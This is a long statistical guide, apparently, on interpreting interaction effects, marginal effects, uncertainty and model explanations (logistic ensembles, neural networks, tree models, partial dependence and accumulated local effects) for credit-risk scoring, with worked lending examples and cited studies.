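Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, tested this on survey data from 12,365 American adults, predicting who had visited a doctor's office in 2000. The interaction between age and education had a statistically significant coefficient, but among people with a predicted probability of about 0.2, the interaction effect was positive for half and negative for the other half. A second model was a probit, which is similar to logistic regression but uses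 a slightly different curve. Its coefficient on being male and uninsured was not significant, yet the interaction effect ranged from −5.8 to 8.3 percentage points and was significant for many people.

The same article cites a review of 72 economics articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. None had interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly. Mize, writing about sociology, complained that far too little had changed in the roughly 15 years since.

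### The case for staying with log odds

"Correctly" in that review assumes that the reader wants effects on the probability, and several people have objected to this. Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, defends reading the interaction as a ratio of odds ratios. His example uses 2,211 American women and asks whether a college degree helps them get a higher-status job. A degree multiplied white women's odds by 2.47. The multiplier for black women was 1.48 times as large, though the difference was not statistically significant. In absolute terms, the degree raised white women's odds by more, 0.47 against 0.36. Buis considers both results accurate. The ratio adjusts for the much lower odds of black women without degrees, and researchers have to decide whether they want that adjustment.

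Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes conceptual interactions, in which one input changes the other's influence, from mechanical ones, which arise because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. The coefficient reflects only conceptual interactions, while the effect on the probability includes both. He recommends using the effect on the probability for practical questions, and the coefficient when the outcome is a stand-in for something unbounded, such as a student's involvement in a class.

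This suggests that lenders should use probabilities to forecast losses, but use the coefficient to judge whether high utilisation is a stronger warning sign among people who have missed payments. If they used probabilities for that too, they would find an interaction between almost any two risk factors.

Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, argued that significance tests on interaction effects are not necessarily informative, and suggested examining the effects without testing them. According to Simonsohn, Greene also considered it nearly meaningless to average an interaction effect that is positive for some people and negative for others. He recommended plotting it across the range of predictions instead.

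Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, replied to researchers who had cited Buis as a reason to report only odds ratios. In their example, a treatment raises a risk from 5% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 19% in another. The odds ratio is 2.11 in both groups, but the probability rises by 5 points in the first group and 9 in the second, and the risk ratio is 2.0 in the first and 1.9 in the second. The interaction is therefore zero on the odds-ratio scale, positive on the difference scale and negative on the risk-ratio scale. They advise reporting it on both the ratio and the difference scales.

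I find no reason in these exchanges to prefer one scale for everything.

Another drawback of the log-odds scale, described in the last section, is that odds ratios for individuals differ from those for a whole population. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) derives this difference for medical treatments and finds that it disappears only when the treatment has no effect.

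### How certain the figures are

All these effects are estimates, because the coefficients come from a sample of past borrowers. The usual way to get a standard error is the delta method, which treats the effect as a straight-line function of the coefficients over the small range in which they are uncertain. In matrix form,

variance of the effect ≈ Jᵀ V J

where V holds the variances and covariances of the coefficients, and J lists how much the effect changes when each coefficient changes slightly.

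The applicant at 20% has a derivative of 6.4 points. Suppose the coefficient b is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the applicant's log odds have a standard error of 0.10, and the two errors are unrelated. The effect b·p(1 − p) changes by p(1 − p) = 0.16 per unit of b and by b·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0.038 per unit of log odds. Its variance is (0.16 × 0.05)² + (0.038 × 0.10)², which gives a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval from about 4.7 to 8.1 points.

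*Uncertainty*, a guide to the statistics package marginaleffects, lists the method's limits. The straight-line approximation is coarse, the coefficient estimates must be roughly normally distributed, and the effect must vary smoothly with the coefficients.

The bootstrap avoids the straight-line approximation by repeating the whole calculation. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, with replacement, then refits the model and recalculates the effect. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the guide's example, the share of people who sought their HIV test results was 4.9 percentage points higher among those over 35 than among those aged 18 to 35, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.7. The bootstrap can take a long time to run when a model is slow to fit. A lender whose borrowers have several loans each should draw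 borrowers rather than loans, because one person's loans tend to go bad together.

Both methods can leave out sources of uncertainty. The delta formula above counts only the uncertainty in the coefficients and treats the applicants in the average as fixed. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the lender averages over 400 applicants, sampling those applicants contributes a standard error of 0.15 points. A bootstrap includes this uncertainty if it recalculates the average on each new sample. Analysts often use the same records to choose the inputs and draw the bins. A bootstrap that refits only the final formula ignores those choices, so the interval comes out too narrow.

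Medical statisticians have studied these problems because they use the same averaging to compare treatments. They predict every patient's outcome with and without the treatment, average each set of predictions, and take the difference. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes newer variance formulas that stay valid even when the logistic model is wrong. That guarantee depends on the trial having assigned treatments at random, so it does not carry over to an input such as a borrower's utilisation, which is not randomly assigned. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (2026) finds that when a model has many inputs relative to the number of patients, the usual variance formula omits a term that does not become negligible in larger samples. A new lender with a few hundred records and dozens of candidate inputs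 could face a similar problem.

Standard errors don't account for the fact that future applicants may differ from past ones, or that the log odds may not change linearly with utilisation. Ten times as many records would cut the interval to about a third of its width, but would not reduce those errors.

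## Ensembles of logistic regressions: a derivative in place of the odds ratio

Marginal effects also work for models that have no fixed odds ratio. The simplest such model is an average of several logistic regressions. Each regression has its own coefficients, but no single odds ratio describes the average, so we have to use the derivative instead.

### A study of 160 small models

Vanderheyden and Priestley (2018), in *Logistic Ensemble Models*, proposed this kind of ensemble for lenders who want better predictions than a single regression gives but must still explain their scores. Their data came from a US credit bureau and covered 11.8 million businesses, with more than 300 facts about each business per quarter from 2006 to 2014. The models used 2006 data to predict default in 2007. They left out businesses with similar defaults in 2006, because these would have been too easy to predict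 and no sensible lender would have approved them.

For each of the four quarters of 2006, they drew 40 random selections containing a quarter of the inputs. They fitted a logistic regression to each selection and let the software drop the inputs that added little. This gave 160 models, which they combined as

P = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λ₁₆₀p₁₆₀

where each p is one model's default probability and each λ is that model's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Vanderheyden and Priestley chose the weights that brought P closest to the actual outcomes, measured by squared error. Only 22 of the 160 models got a weight above zero.

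For comparison, an experienced analyst built a single logistic regression by hand in about two weeks. The analyst binned and transformed the inputs, removed near-duplicates and finished with 22 inputs. The ensemble took two days. On validation data from 2006, it reached a KS of almost 58, against 54 for the hand-built model, and it stayed ahead in every later year.

The ensemble could draw on all 300 inputs, while the analyst cut down the inputs for the hand-built model and so lost perhaps 28% of their variation, by the researchers' own estimate. The ensemble's gain may therefore come from the extra inputs and not from the averaging. A single regression on all 300 inputs, with a penalty on large coefficients, would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't fit one.

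They also didn't test a tree ensemble or a neural network, so a lender can't tell how much accuracy it would give up by choosing this method instead. They report a concordance (a measure close to AUC) of 85.2% for the hand-built model but call it unavailable for the ensemble, although it can be calculated from the scores. They give no confidence interval for the KS gap. They derive a formula for explaining the ensemble but don't apply it to a borrower or check the signs it produces.

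### Why there is no constant odds ratio

A single logistic regression has one odds ratio per input because its odds are e^z. In an average of two models with equal weights, the odds of default are

P/(1 − P) = (p₁ + p₂)/(2 − p₁ − p₂)

When the input rises, p₁ and p₂ move along different curves, and nothing cancels when the new odds are divided by the old.

Suppose a lender averages these two models, where u is utilisation as a fraction of the limit and d is the number of late payments:

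Model A: log odds = −3 + 4u

Model B: log odds = −2 + 0.5u + 1.5d

| | Heavy card user | Late payer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, u | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Late payments, d | 0 | 2 |
| Model A | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Model B | 16.8% | 75.0% |
| Ensemble | 35.9% | 42.5% |
| Ensemble after ten more points of utilisation | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| Odds ratio for those ten points | 1.24 | 1.11 |

Ten more points of utilisation multiply everyone's odds by 1.49 in model A alone and by 1.05 in model B alone. The heavy card user's prediction changes more than the late payer's because she is near the middle of model A's curve, where it is steepest. The late payer is on the flat part of that curve, and model B's prediction hardly changes with utilisation.

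The table shows that the change in odds under the ensemble is easy to calculate for any one applicant, but the lender has no single figure to publish for all of them. Vanderheyden and Priestley write that calculating a change in odds isn't viable for the ensemble.

The odds ratio would vary even if every model had the same coefficient b. The slope of the ensemble's log odds would then be

b × (1 − V/(P(1 − P)))

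where V is the weighted variance of the models' predictions for that applicant. The more the models disagree about someone, the weaker the effect on the log odds. The same arithmetic shrank the odds ratio from 1.49 to 1.38 in the earlier example of borrowers with steady and irregular work.

A lender could avoid all this by averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities. Models A and B would become −2.5 + 2.25u + 0.75d, an ordinary logistic regression in which ten more points of utilisation multiply everyone's odds by 1.25. The 22 models in the study would combine into one long scorecard. Vanderheyden and Priestley don't discuss this option, so we don't know how much of the four-point gain in KS would remain.

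### The slope of the ensemble

The weights λ are the same for every applicant, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes. A logistic regression with coefficient b has a slope of b·p(1 − p), and the slope of the ensemble with respect to input i is therefore

∂P/∂xᵢ = λ₁b₁ᵢp₁(1 − p₁) + λ₂b₂ᵢp₂(1 − p₂) + …

where bₖᵢ is the coefficient on that input in model k. A model that omits the input contributes zero.

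For the heavy card user, model A contributes 0.5 × 4 × 0.550 × 0.450 = 0.495 and model B contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.168 × 0.832 = 0.035, which sum to a slope of 0.53 per unit of u. One unit is the entire credit limit, so ten more points of utilisation add about 5.3 percentage points to her default probability (the exact increase is 5.1). For the late payer, the slope is 0.23.

Vanderheyden and Priestley suggest multiplying the slope by the size of a change to estimate its effect. As in a single regression, this works for a change of ten points but fails for large changes. If the heavy card user cut her utilisation from 0.8 to 0.2, the estimated fall would be 0.53 × 0.6 = 0.318, from 35.9% to 4.1%, but her probability would fall by only 0.244, to 11.5%. A lender that relied on this estimate and had a cutoff at 10% would tell her to expect approval and then refuse her.

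Scoring an applicant again with the new utilisation gives the exact change in score and requires evaluating only 22 short formulas, so the approximation isn't needed.

### Whether the scores are "rational"

Vanderheyden and Priestley say that regulated lenders need scores that are interpretable and "rational", meaning that better credit behaviour must lead to a better score. They present the ensemble as meeting both requirements.

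Because no model can have a negative weight, an input with a positive coefficient in every model that uses it has a positive slope in the ensemble for every applicant. But the procedure doesn't ensure that an input's coefficients have the same sign across models. The researchers deliberately skipped any check for correlated inputs, which are the usual cause of reversed signs. Each model also used a different random selection of inputs, so an input might have a positive coefficient in one model and a negative one in another, depending on which other inputs were selected.

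Suppose model C has a coefficient of +1 on missed payments and model D has −1, with equal weights. The slope of the ensemble is

0.5 × [p_C(1 − p_C) − p_D(1 − p_D)]

which is positive when model C's prediction is closer to 50% than model D's, and negative when it is further away. Two applicants, Ruth and Omar, have different records but the same score.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% | 10% |
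| Model D | 10% | 30% |
| Ensemble | 20% | 20% |
| Slope per missed payment, in percentage points | +6.0 | −6.0 |
| Ensemble after one more missed payment | 28.9% | 18.4% |

One more missed payment raises Ruth's predicted default probability and lowers Omar's. A second would raise Omar's to 25.3%, so the direction of the effect can change even for one person. In a single logistic regression without interactions or squared terms, a coefficient can have the wrong sign, but the sign is the same for everyone, and a validator can find the error by reading the list of coefficients. In the ensemble, a validator has to calculate the slope for each applicant.

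Researchers have found similar reversals in other flexible models fitted to real credit records. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) describes an unconstrained model of credit card default that scored people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, so the model was fitting noise. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives a case in which an applicant who has just missed a payment would get a better score by waiting another month to pay. Lenders can prevent this by training with monotone constraints, which let the score move in only one direction as an input rises. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that these constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly when the direction is right.

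A changing sign isn't always an error. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) fitted a neural network to 91,767 US commercial mortgages and found ranges of the loan-to-value ratio (the debt as a share of the property's value) in which default became more common as the property's income rose. Bandyopadhyay attributes this to owners who could pay but chose to default because the property was worth too little. That is plausible for companies, though he also writes that a rational owner will generally keep paying while the income covers the debt, which counts against the explanation. A lender that forced the sign to be constant would miss the pattern. It is hard to think of a similar explanation for missed payments on a consumer's record.

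Correlated models cause a further problem for explanations. Vanderheyden and Priestley are not concerned about them because the method for choosing weights still finds a best solution, although there may be several. That is fine for prediction, but if one model uses total utilisation and another uses average utilisation per card, many pairs of weights fit almost equally well, as many pairs of coefficients did in a single regression. Each pair gives total utilisation a different slope, so the reasons an applicant receives would depend on which pair the software happened to return.

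### Reporting the slope at average values

For reports to regulators, Vanderheyden and Priestley suggest calculating the slope with every input at its mean or median. This is the marginal effect at the mean, and it works worse for an ensemble than for a single regression, where it at least always has the right sign.

If Ruth and Omar were the lender's only applicants, then at the average of their inputs both models would have the same log odds, −1.52, and the two halves of the slope would cancel exactly. The report would show that missed payments have no effect on the score, although one more missed payment would change Ruth's default probability by 8.9 points.

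Less extreme models also give misleading figures. Averaging the heavy card user and the late payer gives a utilisation of 0.5 and one late payment. The slope for utilisation at that point is 0.45, but the average of their two slopes is 0.38. Using medians tends to understate the slope, because the median borrower has no late payments and modest card use. With a utilisation of 0.2 and no late payments, the slope is 0.21, well under half the slope for the heavy card user, who is more likely to ask for an explanation.

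For each input, a more useful report would give the range of slopes across real applicants and the share of applicants whose slope has the wrong sign. With the formula above, a computer could calculate both in minutes for a portfolio of ordinary size.

### Neural networks

Vanderheyden and Priestley consider neural networks unsuitable for credit decisions because nobody can interpret their weights, though they mention that Equifax, a credit bureau, had developed a network that supplies reasons for its scores. Their own ensemble is also a small neural network. Like a basic network, it feeds the inputs into a layer of logistic formulas, known as hidden units, and combines their outputs. It differs in that its 22 hidden units were fitted separately and its output weights add up to 1.

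The derivative therefore carries over. If a network has hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, with output weights v, and a final logistic formula turns their weighted sum into a probability P, then

∂P/∂xᵢ = P(1 − P) × [v₁b₁ᵢh₁(1 − h₁) + v₂b₂ᵢh₂(1 − h₂) + …]

The part in brackets is the same as before, and P(1 − P) is the slope of the final formula. Suppose a network uses models A and B as its hidden units and has final log odds of −3 + 4h_A + 2h_B. For the heavy card user, the probability is 38.6% and the slope for utilisation is 0.237 × (4 × 4 × 0.248 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.140) = 0.97. Each additional layer adds another round of multiplication. Software for training networks already computes derivatives this way, so the slopes take little extra computation.

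In *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016), Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke describe an early large-scale use of a neural network in lending. They trained a network with five hidden layers on the monthly records of more than 120 million US mortgages from 1995 to 2014, with 272 inputs per loan. The network predicts whether, in the next month, a borrower will stay current, fall behind, or pay off the loan early.

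For borrowers who were up to date, the number of times they had been 30 days late in the past year had the largest effect on whether they would fall behind. With the other inputs at their averages, the predicted chance of falling behind was under 0.5% for borrowers with no such late payments, about 4% for one, 7% for two and 12% for three. The first late payment multiplies the odds by more than eight, and the second and third by about 1.8 each. An ordinary logistic regression with the raw count as an input would apply the same ratio to all three. A scorecard with a separate bin for each count could handle this pattern, but the analyst would have to know to look for it.

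To rank the inputs, they averaged the absolute value of the derivative over the data, because otherwise effects in opposite directions would cancel. Their example is the curve y = x² between −1 and 1. A straight line fitted to it has a slope of zero, so x appears not to matter. The derivative, 2x, also averages zero, but its absolute value averages 1. In the mortgage data, a logistic regression understated the effect of the loan balance on early repayment and overstated the effect of interest rates.

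The input with the largest average derivative isn't necessarily the one that matters most for prediction. Removing state unemployment hurt the network's predictions most, but the loan balance had the largest derivative for early repayment. The derivative measures how the prediction for one outcome responds to a small change in an input, whereas removing the input tests how much the model relies on it for all outcomes together.

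Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, applied derivatives to individual credit card customers. They trained a small network with 23 inputs on 25,000 customers and tested it on another 5,000. To rank the inputs overall, they squared each derivative, averaged the squares over the customers and took the square root. For a single customer, they scored each input by its share of the sum of the squared derivatives. The overall ranking took half a second for 25,000 customers. LIME, which explains each prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, took six hours and gave a similar ranking. Both methods ranked the latest repayment status first.

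Squares, like sizes, hide the direction of the effect, which an applicant needs to know. The shares also depend on the units. For the heavy card user in the averaged ensemble, the derivatives are 0.53 for utilisation and 0.105 for late payments, which gives utilisation 96% of the sum of squares. If the lender recorded utilisation in tens of percentage points, the derivative would be 0.053 and the share would drop to 20%, even though the model and the applicant would be the same. Sirignano's team avoided part of this problem by dividing every input by its standard deviation before training.

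Overall rankings can also miss inputs that matter to only a few people. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) points this out and proposes curves that show how an input's derivatives are spread across the data. Suppose the derivative for bankruptcy history is 0.01 for 999 of 1,000 applicants and 0.5 for the other, while the derivative for income is 0.03 for everyone. Horel's measure gives 0.019 for bankruptcy history and 0.03 for income, so bankruptcy history ranks lower, even though one applicant's score is far more sensitive to it than to income.

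### Models that produce a coefficient for each applicant

Some newer models try to give each applicant a set of linear coefficients that a lender could read like a scorecard. These coefficients often aren't slopes, although they look like them.

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, studied networks that take in a person's data and output one weight per input. The prediction is the sum of each weight times its input, plus a constant. The λ weights in the logistic ensemble are fixed, but here every weight can change when an input changes. The slope of the prediction with respect to the first input is therefore that input's weight plus the effect the input has on the prediction by changing the weights. A reader who looks only at the weight misses the second part.

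They show that a network can predict accurately with badly wrong weights. If y = x₁ + 3x₂, then y is 14 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 4. A network can reach 14 with the correct weights, 1 and 3, or with weights of 7 and 0, which make the second input look irrelevant. In a test with simulated data, the true slopes for one case were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009. It had put almost all of the prediction into the constant, and its predictions were still nearly as accurate as the noise in the data allowed.

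They add a penalty during training so that the linear rule for each case also predicts the network's output at artificial points between that case and its neighbours. With the penalty, the weights became 0.656 and 0.913 and the accuracy hardly changed. On a standard set of 1,000 German loan applicants, the AUC was 0.784 with the penalty and 0.794 without it. Ordinary logistic regression also scored 0.784, and its average AUC over all seven real data sets was slightly higher than the new model's, 0.820 against 0.818.

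In *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*, Masini and Medeiros (2025) avoid the problem by splitting the inputs into two groups and using a random forest on one group to choose the coefficients for the other. A lender could let the coefficient on utilisation depend on income and missed payments, and that coefficient would be the true slope as long as utilisation played no part in choosing it. They also derive confidence intervals for the coefficients and a test of whether the coefficients differ between people, neither of which exists for the 160-model ensemble. However, the prediction must be a straight line in utilisation for any given person, so a predicted probability could rise above 100%.

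Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, add a separate linear correction for each case to a linear rule shared by all cases. A large model pretrained on tables finds the 400 past records most similar to the case, and the method fits the correction to them. Across four collections of data sets, the method's average accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points of the large model's and higher than that of the best tree ensemble.

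The coefficients determine the final linear score, but Eisenberg and colleagues warn that they don't explain how an input affects which past records the method retrieves. The coefficients also don't break down the final probability, because the method cuts scores off at 0 and 1 and rescales them. An applicant who pays down her card may be matched with different past borrowers and get different coefficients, so paying it down could make a difference even if her current coefficient on utilisation is zero. To find out what would happen, the lender has to change her utilisation and rerun the whole procedure, including the search for similar borrowers.

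## Tree ensembles: changes in steps instead of slopes

An average of logistic regressions has no fixed odds ratio, but it still has a slope for every applicant. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees have no useful slope because their predictions stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump, like the points on a binned scorecard. An analyst has to use forward differences instead.

### Why the slope is zero

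A decision tree makes the same prediction for every case in a final group, or leaf. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) includes an example tree that forecasts how much Apple's share price will swing. If yesterday's volatility was 18.44% or less, the forecast is 17.58%. If it was between 18.44% and 26.10%, the forecast is 25.22%. The forecast is the same whether yesterday's volatility was 12% or 18%, but it jumps by more than seven percentage points when yesterday's volatility passes 18.44%.

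Combining trees makes the flat regions smaller and more numerous but doesn't remove them, because a sum or average of constants is also constant. Twenty trees that each split once, on 20 different inputs, divide applicants into 2²⁰ (just over a million) flat regions.

Here is a boosted model with two small trees:

log odds = −2.0 + 0.8 (if utilisation is above 0.75) + 0.6 (if utilisation is above 0.50)

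| Utilisation | Log odds | Default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.75 | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| Above 0.75 | −0.6 | 35.4% |

An applicant with a utilisation of 0.80 has a default probability of 35.4%. It would be the same at 0.76 but 19.8% at 0.74. If her card limit is 10,000 dollars, owing 7,501 dollars instead of 7,500 raises the probability from 19.8% to 35.4%. The derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.50 and 0.75, where it doesn't exist because the prediction jumps.

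Crossing 0.75 multiplies the odds by e^0.8 = 2.23. This factor resembles an odds ratio but applies only to people who cross that threshold. In a larger model, where one tree can test several inputs in turn, the size of the jump also depends on the applicant's other inputs.

Software can estimate a slope numerically by raising and lowering the input by a small step and dividing the difference in predictions by twice the step. For the applicant at 0.80, the estimate depends on the size of the step.

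| Step | Predictions compared | Numerical slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at 0.79 and 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.06 | at 0.74 and 0.86 | 1.30 |
| 0.10 | at 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | at 0.60 and 1.00 | 0.39 |

The last three slopes all come from dividing the same jump of 15.7 percentage points by different widths. Using ten more points of her limit would not change her risk, and using ten fewer would lower it by 15.7 points. A slope of 1.30 wrongly implies that using ten more would raise her risk by 13 points.

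### Choosing the step

Scholbeck and colleagues propose forward marginal effects, which avoid this problem because they are forward differences that aren't divided by the step size. In a tree model, a large enough step will often cross a split and give a nonzero effect.

They advise choosing a step that suits the question. A doctor might use five kilograms of body weight instead of one, because losing one kilogram may have little effect and a patient could act on advice to lose five. A lender could use the amount of debt an applicant might realistically pay off in a few months. If there is no natural step, the analyst can use one unit, one standard deviation, or a fraction of the interquartile range.

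With a tree model, it helps to try several step sizes. If the applicant at 0.80 cuts her utilisation by four points, her default probability doesn't change. A five-point cut lowers it to 19.8%, where it stays until a 30-point cut lowers it to 11.9%. A lender with a 15% cutoff that tried only a ten-point step would report a large improvement, although she would still be refused.

Some effects appear only when several inputs change together. Suppose a model has base log odds of −2.0 and one tree, which adds 1.0 if utilisation is above 50% or the loan is above 15,000 dollars. An applicant with 60% utilisation who asks for 18,000 dollars has a default probability of 26.9%. Her probability stays the same if she only lowers her utilisation to 50% or only reduces the loan to 15,000 dollars. If she does both, it falls to 11.9%. An analyst who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither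 input affects her risk.

The effects of two inputs can also add together with almost no interaction. In *fmeffects*, a paper on software for these calculations, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. on each of 731 days. Raising the temperature by five degrees Celsius increased the prediction by an average of 307 rentals a day. Lowering the humidity by ten percentage points increased it by 108, and doing both increased it by 414, almost exactly the sum.

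### Whether the change is gradual

The non-linearity measure, the second number that Scholbeck and colleagues report beside a forward difference, shows whether half a step has about half the effect. It follows the prediction along the path from start to finish and compares it with a straight line between the two ends:

measure = 1 − (squared gaps between the prediction and the line) / (squared gaps between the prediction and its own average)

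Both sums of gaps cover the whole path. A value of 1 means the path is perfectly straight, 0 means the line describes it no better than a single average would, and a negative value means the line does worse than the average.

For the applicant at 0.80, the prediction jumps exactly halfway through a ten-point cut in utilisation, which gives a measure of 0.67. With a six-point cut, the jump comes near the end and the measure is −0.4. A path with one jump can't score above 0.67, and if the change in utilisation crosses no split, the formula divides zero by zero. Three equal, evenly spaced jumps already score 0.91, which is above the 0.9 that Scholbeck and colleagues treat as approximately straight. A boosted model with many small jumps can therefore pass the test although its slope is zero at nearly every point. This seems reasonable, because many small jumps add up to a nearly steady change.

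In the bicycle model, the measure averaged only 0.36 for the joint change in temperature and humidity, so half the change might not have half the effect. For joint steps, the measure also assumes that all the inputs move in proportion, so it gives no information about a path on which humidity falls first and temperature rises later.

### Averages within groups

In a tree model, an average effect can hide large differences between applicants. Suppose the two-tree lender has 1,000 applicants spread evenly between 0 and 100% utilisation, and raises utilisation by ten points for everyone below 90%. Of those 900 people, 100 cross the first threshold and their risk rises by 7.9 points, 100 cross the second and theirs rises by 15.7, and 700 see no change. The average increase is 2.6 points, but no applicant's risk rises by that amount. With a one-point step, only about 20 people would cross a threshold,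 so the average would depend entirely on them.

Scholbeck and colleagues prefer separate averages for groups with similar effects. To find the groups, they calculate everyone's effect and then fit a single decision tree to those effects. The tree's splits describe who responds differently. For the 900 applicants, an ideal tree would separate those with utilisation of 40–50% and of 65–75% from the rest.

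They tested forward marginal effects on a standard artificial formula with ten inputs, only five of which affect the outcome. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible model that doesn't use trees, on 1,000 cases and raised each input by 0.1. For two inputs with straight-line effects, the true average changes were 1.0 and 0.5, and the estimates were 0.92 and 0.46. For one of the inputs with no effect, the estimate was about zero.

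Another input, x₃, does affect the outcome, but it enters the formula as 20(x₃ − 0.5)², so its positive and negative effects cancel, like those of the curve y = x² in the last section. They average exactly zero over the range where the step fits.

Another simulation added random noise to data in which part of the true relationship was a straight line. The fitted model curved in that part, and so did the effects calculated from it, because forward marginal effects describe the model exactly, including its mistakes.

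The applied example used 4,898 Portuguese white wines, which tasters had rated on a scale from 1 to 10. Raising a wine's pH by 0.3 changed the predicted rating by about zero on average. The predicted rating rose by 0.12 for wines with at most 11.4% alcohol and fell by 0.39 for stronger ones. Repeating the search for a split 500 times on random portions of the data gave the same split every time.

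The random forest of bicycle rentals gave a similar result. Raising the temperature by five degrees increased predicted rentals by an average of 728 on days at or below about 16 degrees and reduced them by an average of 196 on warmer days, so the overall average increase of 307 described neither group well. The effects still varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 437 and 355 rentals, compared with 611 overall.

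The groups can be less stable than they were for wine, because a small change in the data can change a decision tree a lot. The confidence intervals that Scholbeck and colleagues suggest also do not account for the use of the same data to set the groups' boundaries. A lender could avoid that error by finding the groups in one half of its records and measuring the effects in the other half.

### Curves for one applicant and for everyone

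An analyst can also plot one applicant's prediction over the whole range of an input, holding her other inputs fixed, instead of picking step sizes. The result is an *individual conditional expectation* curve. For the applicant above, it is a staircase with levels at 11.9%, 19.8% and 35.4%. With a cutoff of 15%, she would have to reduce her utilisation to 50% to be approved. A forward marginal effect is the difference in height between two points on this curve.

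Averaging these curves over all applicants gives the *partial dependence* curve:

PD(v) = average of f(v, other inputs) over all applicants

A partial dependence curve shows what the average prediction would be if every applicant had the value v and kept their other inputs. The difference between two points on the curve generally isn't the average marginal effect. In the two-tree model, the curve is flat between 80% and 90% utilisation, but raising each applicant's actual utilisation by ten points adds 2.6 points to the prediction on average. Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the two measures agree when the prediction is a straight line in the input, which a tree's prediction never is unless the tree ignores the input.

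Partial dependence is an average, so it can also hide opposite effects. A curve for pH in the wine model could look nearly flat even if the individual curves for strong and weak wines went in opposite directions.

### Applicants who cannot exist

Both kinds of curve change one input and hold the rest fixed, but some inputs can't change alone. Utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the limit. Suppose a lender's model uses all three. It contains the two trees above, a third tree that adds 0.5 to the log odds if the balance is above 6,000 dollars, and a fourth that subtracts 0.4 if the limit is above 12,000 dollars.

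| Change | Balance | Limit | Utilisation | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% | 47.5% |
| Utilisation set to 50% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 18.2% |
| Pays off 3,000 dollars | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 11.9% |
| Limit raised to 16,000 dollars | 8,000 | 16,000 | 50% | 13.0% |

No borrower could match the second row, because a person who owes 8,000 dollars on a limit of 10,000 uses 80% of it. If the cutoff is 15%, the lender would conclude from that row that cutting utilisation to 50% isn't enough, but both ways of reaching 50% would win approval.

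A prediction for an impossible applicant cannot be checked against any loan record. Two models could make the same predictions for every real person and different ones for the second row, and the training data would provide no basis for choosing between them.

Checking the range of each input doesn't catch impossible combinations of inputs. The software of Löwe and colleagues can drop any case in which a step takes an input outside its observed range, and it dropped 48 of the 731 days when they raised the temperature by five degrees. But a balance of 8,000 dollars, a limit of 10,000 and a utilisation of 50% are all ordinary values, so the impossible applicant would pass. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a stricter test, which trains a second model to tell real records from points scattered evenly over the ranges of the inputs. If a case looks more like a scattered point than a real record,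 the analyst treats its prediction with suspicion. This test works poorly when there are many inputs, because the scattered points leave most of the space empty.

When inputs are linked by arithmetic, a simpler solution is for the lender to define the step as something a borrower does, such as paying off 3,000 dollars, and recalculate every input that depends on it before scoring her again. The same method works for opening a new account, which changes the average age of her accounts.

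### Accumulated local effects

Most links between inputs are tendencies rather than exact formulas. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high limits. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that such links can distort partial dependence. He generated 200 cases with two inputs that were nearly equal in every case, set the outcome to x₁ + x₂², and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. At x₁ = 0.2, partial dependence averages the tree's predictions over all values of x₂, including high values that never occurred with a low x₁. The tree had no training data for those combinations and its predictions there were far too high, so the curve was badly wrong.

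A *marginal plot* instead averages the predictions only for people who actually have a given value of the input. This is close to what a lender gets when it tabulates average risk by utilisation band. The plot uses only realistic cases, but it mixes the input's effect with the effects of other inputs correlated with it. In Apley's example, the marginal plots for the two inputs were nearly the same, although one input has a straight-line effect and the other a curved one.

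Apley's solution, *accumulated local effects*, has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals that each hold about the same number of people.
2. For each person in an interval, predict twice, with the input at the upper edge and at the lower edge and everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

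Each person's value changes only to the edges of their own interval, so the cases stay close to real ones. Subtracting also removes the other input. With the formula x₁ + x₂², the difference between edges a and b is (b + x₂²) − (a + x₂²) = b − a. Apley's curves for the 100-leaf tree were close to the true effects. He repeated the exercise 50 times with neural networks, and the accumulated curves were close every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use.

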